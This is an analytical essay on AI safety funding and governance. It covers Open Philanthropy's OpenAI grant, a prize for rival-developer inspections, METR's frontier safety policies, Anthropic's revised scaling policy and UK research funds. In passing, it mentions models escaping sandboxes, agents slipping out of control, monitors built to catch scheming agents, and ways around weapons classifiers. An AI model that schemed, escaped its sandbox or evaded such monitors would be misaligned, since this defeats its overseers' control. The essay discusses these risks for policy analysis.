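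OpenAI then planned to change its structure again. *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes an open letter that urged state attorneys general to investigate the plan, in an attempt to block it. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which now plans to make safety grants. By then Open Philanthropy's grant had run out, and its director had left OpenAI's board four years earlier. OpenAI's announcement does not connect the restructuring with the grant.

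### The dispute over the board seat

Critics objected within weeks of the announcement. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy gave an eighth as much, also over three years, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied alignment (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

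The money probably meant more to OpenAI than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 shows it spent roughly $30 million, so the grant's $10 million a year was about a third of its budget. This doesn't refute his point about endorsement, since OpenAI could have wanted both the money and the endorsement.

Supporters and critics debated the grant again in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with safety researchers and funders, in a discussion titled *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs ...* One defender thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made. The defender argued that the board seat was cheap and had brought more emphasis on alignment, but named no decision that Karnofsky had changed.

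The same defender conceded to the critics that the grant may have served as an endorsement that encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI. The defender guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but added that the grant was not responsible for most of them joining and that their presence was probably good overall. If the grant accounted for 2 percent of that effect, it brought advanced AI forward by four days to three weeks.

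A speed-up of a few days has to be weighed against the grant's benefits. The defender called the grant an excellent trade if it made the race 0.001 percent faster (less than an hour over ten years) and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. Another participant thought the speed-up was much larger. The critic who had raised the point felt that a 0.1 percent speed-up, or about four days in ten years, would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was unsure and open to persuasion. None of them had measured either effect.

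One commenter cited OpenAI's July 2023 promise of 20 percent of its computing power for alignment research over four years as evidence that the grant had worked. But Karnofsky had left two years earlier, and nobody in the discussion traced the promise to him. Another commenter objected that the 20 percent applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, when the amount used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20 percent of 2023's computing power would be less than 0.1 percent of 2027's. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the promise in May 2024.

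Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which participants copied into the discussion. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said the purpose of the grant was largely to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, but gave no example of a decision that came out differently because he was there.

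Both sides are therefore short of evidence. The critics can plausibly explain how the grant could have sped up the race, but they cannot separate its effect from the effects of OpenAI's other donors and OpenAI's own reputation. The defenders rely on testimony from people sympathetic to the funder. Because board discussions are confidential, the best source would have been the review that Open Philanthropy planned for the end of the grant's three years. A participant who asked in 2023 for Karnofsky's later view of the grant was referred to the podcast interview rather than a review.

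It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million. If it would have sought investors before 2019, the grant delayed commercial pressure on it. If other donors would have filled the gap, the money changed little and the board seat was the main effect. If no one would have filled it, the grant paid for experiments that OpenAI could not otherwise have afforded, most of them aimed at making AI more capable.

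The grant's effect on other developers' incentives is easier to judge. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board did not cause a rival that neglected safety in 2018 to lose customers or pay a fine. The grant could have influenced such a rival only by making safety research more respectable, which many other things had also done by 2023.

### A prize for inspections between rivals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize pays for inspections that the fund calls "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted". The name suggests that staff from one frontier developer help examine another's precautions under independent supervision. The inspections are meant to cover security dangers that arise before a model's release. The fund's examples are leaks from a laboratory and a model escaping its sandbox, the sealed computer environment in which developers test it.

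The company that runs the fund will pay the prize for "initiating" such inspections. That wording could cover a developer that invites a rival in, and perhaps an outside group that persuades two developers to agree. According to Manifund, there is no deadline or formal application, but anyone unsure can ask in advance whether they qualify. The fund will also consider grants for planned inspections, so organisers need not cover all the costs themselves before they win.

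The size of the prize depends on how much other donors give. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, guarantees $5 million and will add up to $5 million more at a matching rate of 1:2. The advertised maximum of $20 million is consistent with him adding $1 for every $2 that others give. In that case, $2 million from other donors would bring the prize to $8 million, and $10 million would bring it to the maximum.

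Manifund listed the prize as open on 1 November 2026 and mentioned no winner, and the fund was still advertising it in mid-November. This is weak evidence that the prize has failed, because two competitors would need time to agree on what the inspectors may see. Rivals make good inspectors because they know where safeguards tend to fail, but that knowledge also makes them the people a developer most wants to hide its methods from. Exchanges between competitors can also raise antitrust questions, which a developer's lawyers would want to settle first.

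According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were already expanding their work with third-party evaluators after a series of incidents, without a prize. The White House Accord also includes a promise of outside audits. A prize for a similar inspection would pay for something likely to happen anyway. An inspection by a rival developer could add something new. NPR describes outside evaluators as having no uniform rules, possible conflicts of interest and much less power than the companies they assess. A rival would depend less on the inspected company's fees and goodwill, but it might exaggerate the faults it finds or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment.

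*AI safety prizes*, an essay by Delaney, distinguishes between push funding, which pays up front, and pull funding, which pays after the fact for work that proved valuable. The 2017 grant was push funding and the inspection prize is pull funding. Delaney argues that prizes work well when the funder cannot predict the winner and can easily verify the result. The fund could ask each of the few frontier developers directly, but a developer knows better than any funder what it would lose from an inspection, and a public offer may attract the one with the least to lose. Verification is harder, because an outsider can confirm that an inspection took place but can't as easily confirm that the inspectors saw everything important.

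### When less than four hours of revenue can matter

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in as much as the full prize in about 3 hours and 44 minutes, and as much as Tallinn's guaranteed $5 million in about 56 minutes. Open Philanthropy's grant was far larger relative to OpenAI's finances in 2017.

Money on this scale is unlikely to motivate a frontier developer. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside such companies because cash motivates outsiders more. The response to SafeBench, a competition for new safety tests, offers some support for this. CAIS reported that it drew nearly a hundred entries with $250,000 in prizes. A first prize was worth $50,000, which may be enough for a researcher to reorganise a year's work, while Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about half a minute.

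For a developer that is nearly willing to hold an inspection, the prize has to cover only the gap between the expected cost and the expected benefit. Much of the cost is staff time and legal work, for which $20 million is a generous budget. Delay is more expensive. If an inspection held up a release by a week and cost Anthropic 2 percent of that week's revenue, the loss would be about $18 million, nearly the whole prize.

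Going first carries an extra risk. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a model in which each firm would prefer to stop racing only once it knows that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first doesn't know whether its rival is the kind that will follow, or how soon the rival will learn that it has stopped.

Inspections could pose a similar problem, although the model does not cover them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection costs each of two developers $25 million, and that each gains trust from customers and regulators worth $40 million if both are inspected. Once one developer has been inspected, the other can follow and come out $15 million ahead, but the first has to take the risk that its rival never follows.

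| Chance that the rival follows | Expected gain from going first | Prize needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +$7m | none |
| 40% | −$9m | $9m |
| 10% | −$21m | $21m |

At 40 percent, a prize of a little over $9 million would persuade one developer to go first, and if the rival followed, it would do so unpaid. At 80 percent, the first developer would go ahead without a prize, so the money would be wasted. At 10 percent, even the maximum prize would be too small. A small payment can therefore have a much larger effect, but only where developers already see a benefit in inspections and each is waiting for another to move. In Clark's account, going first is more attractive when news travels faster, because a willing rival responds sooner. An inspection that both developers kept secret would lose that advantage.

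The first inspection could also make later ones cheaper if the two developers published their confidentiality agreement and procedure, since other pairs would save on legal work. Developers that never competed for the prize would benefit too, but this would still not penalise those that refused inspection. The offer, as advertised, also does not include payment for a second inspection a year later, when the models and security systems will have changed. Developers would have a lasting reason to repeat the exercise only if customers, insurers or regulators began to count a missing inspection against them.

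## METR and the spread of frontier safety policies

Grants can also pay outsiders to work out what developers should do, in the hope that developers will then do it without being paid to. The best-known case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of the most advanced AI systems. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer publish in advance which test results would make it stop and what it would have to fix before continuing. Within eighteen months, twelve companies had published such a document, which METR now calls a frontier safety policy.

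### Who pays METR

METR is funded mostly by donations, though a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money was for testing whether models can act as autonomous agents and for helping companies and governments run such tests, while the research institute RAND did parallel work on misuse. Other donors METR names include Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's list, which is incomplete, does not include Coefficient Giving.

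The Audacious grant arrived a year after the 2023 proposal, so it can't have funded that work. Earlier, smaller donations did, which makes the proposal cheap by the standards of today's safety funding.

METR has never taken money from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example. At the time, METR was also open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift from an employee of a frontier developer.

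### The 2023 proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out five things that a developer's policy should cover:

- **Limits:** which signs of dangerous capability would make it unsafe to go on making models more capable.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain the danger.
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch early warnings in time.
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and it can't improve its safeguards quickly.
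- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

METR hoped the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who wanted to halt AI development and someone who thought the worry was premature could both accept a rule that developers must stop if tests find a dangerous capability and can otherwise continue.

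METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It described the policies as a first step and as practice for later regulation, because companies could try out tests and safeguards faster than legislators could. Readers worried that people would take the policies as a substitute for regulation, and a month after publication METR rewrote a passage to say that it did not intend them as one.

It also proposed an exception to address the problem that the racing models describe, in which cautious developers slow down and careless ones don't. In some scenarios, a developer could continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

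### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for familiar chemical and biological weapons. An AI system meets it if the system could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Systems that meet the threshold require a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content. Trusted users can get an exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around them, and it guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

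Anthropic turned on these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026), which announced the third version of the policy, said that the company had developed more accurate classifiers because it needed to comply, and that the cost had been reasonable. This is the clearest example of a frontier safety policy changing what a developer did, although it rests on Anthropic's own account.

The same announcement shows how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company adopted the safeguards as a precaution,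 but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act.

Thresholds that look alike can also use different baselines. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quoted Anthropic as comparing what an attacker could do using the model with what the same attacker could do using the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's later threshold, which METR quoted in December, uses the tools available in 2021. A model looks more helpful against the older baseline, so it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

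### Twelve policies and six missing ones

| Date | What happened | Policies published |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its policy, and sixteen companies promise policies at a summit in Seoul | 3 |
| March 2025 | METR counts the policies, after four more companies have joined the Seoul pledge | 12 |
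| December 2025 | METR counts them again | 12 |

Nine of the twelve companies published their policies after the Seoul summit: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories had promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several policies came out that month, after which the spread stopped.

By December 2025, six of the twenty signatories had published no framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two others produced something other than what they had promised, IBM a summary of its existing practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul pledge was voluntary, so missing the deadline carried no fine.

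The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements each policy contains. Comparing it with the March edition shows that little changed in nine months.

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
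| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | 7 |
| When and how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Oversight and accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

In March 2025, the only element that all twelve policies shared was a provision for changing the policy. In December, four of the twelve still had no conditions for halting development, the part of METR's proposal most likely to cost a developer money.

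METR's tables record whether a policy contains an element, but not how good that element is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded policies from the same number of developers and gave them low marks. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the policies had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

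Both assessments graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. But a vague policy still benefits the company, because nobody can show that it broke an unclear commitment.

### What breaking a policy costs

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year. On the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short:

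- Its latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. Both changes may have been justified, because the shorter interval had rushed the testers and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But Anthropic was rewriting rules it had broken, and it faced no penalty that outsiders could see. The public knows about the shortfalls because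 Anthropic reported them, so a developer that kept quiet would have looked better.

Anthropic also changed the policy just as it had to meet one of its requirements. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to withstand. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks ASL-3 was meant to address.

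In the earlier formula for a firm's incentive, the expected loss from breaking a voluntary policy is therefore small. Any larger effect would have to come from people who care about safety and can take their work or money elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such an effect in recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

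If he is right, developers that ignore a good practice lose talented applicants, even if they never dealt with METR. That would be an important sector-wide incentive, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. The evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story, and he doesn't say whether any applicant ever chose Anthropic for its safety policy. It is also unclear whether applicants go elsewhere when a company weakens its policy.

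Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such policies, so a breach now has legal consequences, which it did not have under the Seoul pledge.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

The central promise in Anthropic's early policies was to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what anyone else did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

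Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

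Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards that more capable models would need were beyond any single company. RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by writing easier requirements for more capable models, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

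In Gan's model of the race, one developer slowing down achieves much less than all three doing so, which supports part of this argument. But in Gan's main example, a slowdown by one developer still makes the world safer, while Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make it more dangerous.

The remaining pledge depends on competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

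| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
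| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind. A promise to pause would hurt a developer most in that situation, which is also where the economic models predict that developers will skimp on safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table leaves out, but it has not promised to.

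The new terms resemble the exception that METR wrote in 2023. If Anthropic decides that the industry's overall risk is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish its reasoning and say what it has done to promote regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, must both approve it. METR had intended its exception as a last resort for a developer that had tried everything else, whereas Anthropic adopted its version before any such emergency had occurred.

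Four more versions followed by July 2026. None restored the pledge.

- **3.1 (2 April)** clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.
- **3.2 (29 April)** let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.
- **3.3 (26 May)** revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
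- **3.4 (8 July)** revised the research threshold again, and required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report.

METR's *Published company policies* still listed 3.4 as the latest version in November.

Anthropic has continued its safety work since replacing promises with published goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. But Anthropic sets the goals and assesses its own results, and the goals, unlike the old pledge, don't oblige the company to stop anything if it misses them.

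### The first test of the new terms

The threshold for automated research soon became relevant. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of such progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Under version 3.4, AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes don't count.

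On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. According to a document about its newest released model, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

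Under version 2.2, a model with capabilities like these would have required safeguards before Anthropic could continue. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has a list of measures to carry out, such as ambitious security research and monitoring of all its critical AI development, and must delay only if one of the situations involving competitors applies.

The revision did not seem to deter investors. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing that month, plus $26 billion privately, at a value of more than $1 trillion. The revision may still have lowered the share price, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for under the old policy. But shareholders have an obvious reason to prefer a company that hasn't promised to stop.

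The trust that now supervises parts of the policy can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Many employees now own valuable shares, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that employees could join the founders against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

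Even so, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard first. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. The delay was also voluntary and did not bind other companies. In his essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would bind them.

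Critics doubt that such discretion can replace a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who listed the revision among several reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were very costly, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it made in version 3.0.

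### Did the policies divert people from better work?

A broader criticism is that the approach took up people and attention that could have gone into regulation. In one online exchange, a critic argued that the largest effect of the enthusiasm for if-then commitments was on where safety researchers chose to work. The critic said that evaluation became the most prestigious job in the field, and that people joined METR and a similar group, Apollo Research, largely because they believed in these policies. The critic would have preferred them to press governments for measures that slow AI directly, such as liability for harm, limits on building data centres or taxes on chips. The critic also knew of no convincing proposal for a law under which a test result would trigger restrictions.

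A defender of the policies replied that evaluation had become popular before the if-then idea and was useful without it, for example in informing governments, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. The defender also argued that attempts to slow AI directly had achieved almost nothing, while the practice of testing for dangers and adding safeguards had changed how companies behaved and had become part of the law in California and Europe.

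The critic first claimed that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its policy, then settled on 15 to 20 percent after the defender objected. The two never agreed on what to compare. The defender thought it unfair to compare one narrow policy idea with every possible kind of direct regulation.

Both participants are partly right about the law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a policy with thresholds and to comply with it, which is much closer to METR's idea than to a tax on chips. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so the state has not decided which test result should stop a model. The claim about talent is harder to assess, because neither participant had figures on where researchers would otherwise have worked, and many of those who like testing models might have made poor lobbyists.

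A related worry is that METR's involvement makes developers look more closely supervised than they are. METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI was easy to mistake for an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, quotes METR's own description of that work as piloting "informal" procedures, without formal arrangements for access. METR has since gone further, running a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of whether AI agents inside those companies could slip out of control. In 2026 it also investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report even while agreeing that the risk was low. Publishing such criticism makes it harder for a developer to use METR's involvement to appear well supervised, but developers still decide how much METR can see.

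### How much credit METR deserves

METR says that it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies, and the dates are consistent with that. Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal, but METR had already been consulting several parties, and Anthropic at the time credited the ARC Evals framework with inspiring its approach. Anthropic's 2026 account of what its policy achieved doesn't mention METR.

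The idea came from a small circle. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Both men were working with Open Philanthropy when it made its OpenAI grant, and Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic. Given these ties between funder, evaluator and developer, Anthropic might well have heard the idea without METR. It would probably have published some kind of safety policy anyway, since its founders had built the company around safety. METR's most likely contribution was to make that policy earlier and more specific, especially on tests of autonomy.

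Any influence METR had on OpenAI and Google DeepMind was less direct. Anthropic says that its example encouraged both to adopt similar policies, but it offers no evidence beyond the timing. There were also other pressures to adopt such policies. For example, several AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test models for the ability to copy themselves. Both developers would plausibly have published something about dangerous capabilities by 2025 anyway.

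For the nine companies that followed, the Seoul pledge is the more likely cause, since most had shown no sign of writing a policy before governments asked them to promise one. METR may have influenced the pledge indirectly. Its proposal cites two 2023 discussions of responsible scaling, a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. The idea had therefore reached politicians quickly, but the summit might have asked for the same thing without METR.

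METR probably deserves much of the credit for the form of these policies, with their thresholds and matching safeguards, but only a little for the number of companies that have one. Without its proposal, most of the twelve companies would probably still have published a safety document, but fewer would have said when they would halt development. Anthropic had made the firmest promise about when it would halt, and after two and a half years it decided that it could not keep such a promise alone.

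## Research funds run by governments and by developers

METR wrote its proposal for the companies that would have to carry it out. Most grant-funded research is less directly connected to company decisions. A university team studies a problem and publishes its results, and then a developer, deployer or regulator has to find them worth using. The UK's AI Security Institute runs two funds for such work, one for the sectors that use AI and one for alignment. A third fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

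### Research on the sectors that use AI

At the Seoul summit in 2024, the UK government announced £8.5 million for Systemic AI Safety Grants. "Systemic" refers to risks that appear when hospitals, banks or schools come to depend on AI, rather than risks from the dangerous abilities of a single model. The UK AI Security Institute wanted the first phase to improve understanding of these risks, build a community of researchers to study them, and find safeguards worth promoting in later phases, all of which could happen without any deployer changing how it used AI.

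According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then judged those on merit and potential impact, and the institute chose 20. No award exceeded £200,000, so the 20 total at most £4 million, less than half of the announced sum.

Some winning projects have no close link to a deployer, such as an Oxford study of how AI should handle hard choices. Others include a possible user. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, is working with Emlyn Square on safe AI for high-hazard environments. Newton's Tree, a health technology company, has a grant to study how clinicians can use and oversee language models. King's College London is partnering with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics on a project about the skills people need to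 work safely with AI-controlled machines.

The UK AI Security Institute expected its 20 grant-funded projects to produce "crucial insights" within 12 months. In May 2026 its *Grants* page still described all 20 as in progress and named no deployer that had adopted a result.

The institute gives more detail on what grantees must deliver under its separate Challenge Fund, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. Grantees report against agreed measures, and the institute normally pays them monthly in arrears as they submit milestone reports. It also asks for research that would not happen without the grant, but applicants have an obvious reason to say that their work depends on the money. This condition does not cover whether a company would use the research.

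### A pooled fund for alignment research

The institute's larger fund, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, foundations and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. This was a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (The foundation's own, much larger total for that year covers more than alignment.)

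The UK AI Security Institute's research fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. Staff then helped 101 shortlisted teams improve their plans, including their explanations of how the research would make a difference. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won between £50,000 and £1 million each. They come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

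In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that £27 million was available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and promised that a second round would open that summer. The round had not opened by 13 August, when the institute's *The Alignment Project* website listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The website also listed the first round's awards as totalling over £27 million. If those awards used up the whole pool, a second round would have needed new money, but the institute gave no reason for the change on the website.

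The institute highlighted three funded projects to show the fund's range, and a company would have very different reasons to adopt each one.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. To reduce the risk of deception, LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue aims of its own. If Scientist AI were safer but less useful than an ordinary AI agent, a developer that switched to it would lose customers.

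Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies mechanism design to the control of AI systems. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested parties behave well. One part of the project examines what designers could gain by deliberately making an AI system forget things, which no employer can do with human staff. The project's most likely users are policymakers and developers that already want better rules.

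At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might help developers steer training towards aligned solutions. The team will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance.

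Developers would want a faster optimiser even if they cared nothing for safety, so the Stanford project may be the easiest to get adopted. It also carries a risk, because faster training has much the same effect as cheaper computing power. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power for every developer can make a disaster more likely.

### The developers' own fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has over $10 million from the Forum's four founding members and from philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an association of developers now manages a fund that pays for independent tests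 of developers' models.

The AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants in April 2024 and requested proposals for a second round late that year. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, which had received more than $5 million between them. Most of the projects deal with dangers that developers already test for. SecureBio is measuring whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Faculty AI is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses, and the University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch an agent that is scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its users did not give it. These "black box" monitors judge an agent by its visible behaviour, without access to its inner workings.

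| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project, first round | AI Safety Fund, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | UK government | Governments, foundations and companies | Developers and philanthropists |
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 | over 100 |
| Awards | 20 | 60 | 11 |
| Average award | at most £200,000 | about £450,000 | at least $450,000 |
| Prospects | Later phases planned, no date | Similar programme "unlikely" in 2026 | Remaining money for "narrowly-scoped" projects |

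The Forum's grants carry the greatest risk of replacing money that developers would have spent anyway. Its founding members have promised in their own safety policies to test for biological and cyber dangers, so the fund may partly spread the cost of that testing. But if grantees publish their tests, developers that never paid into the fund can use them too. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

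### The OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants

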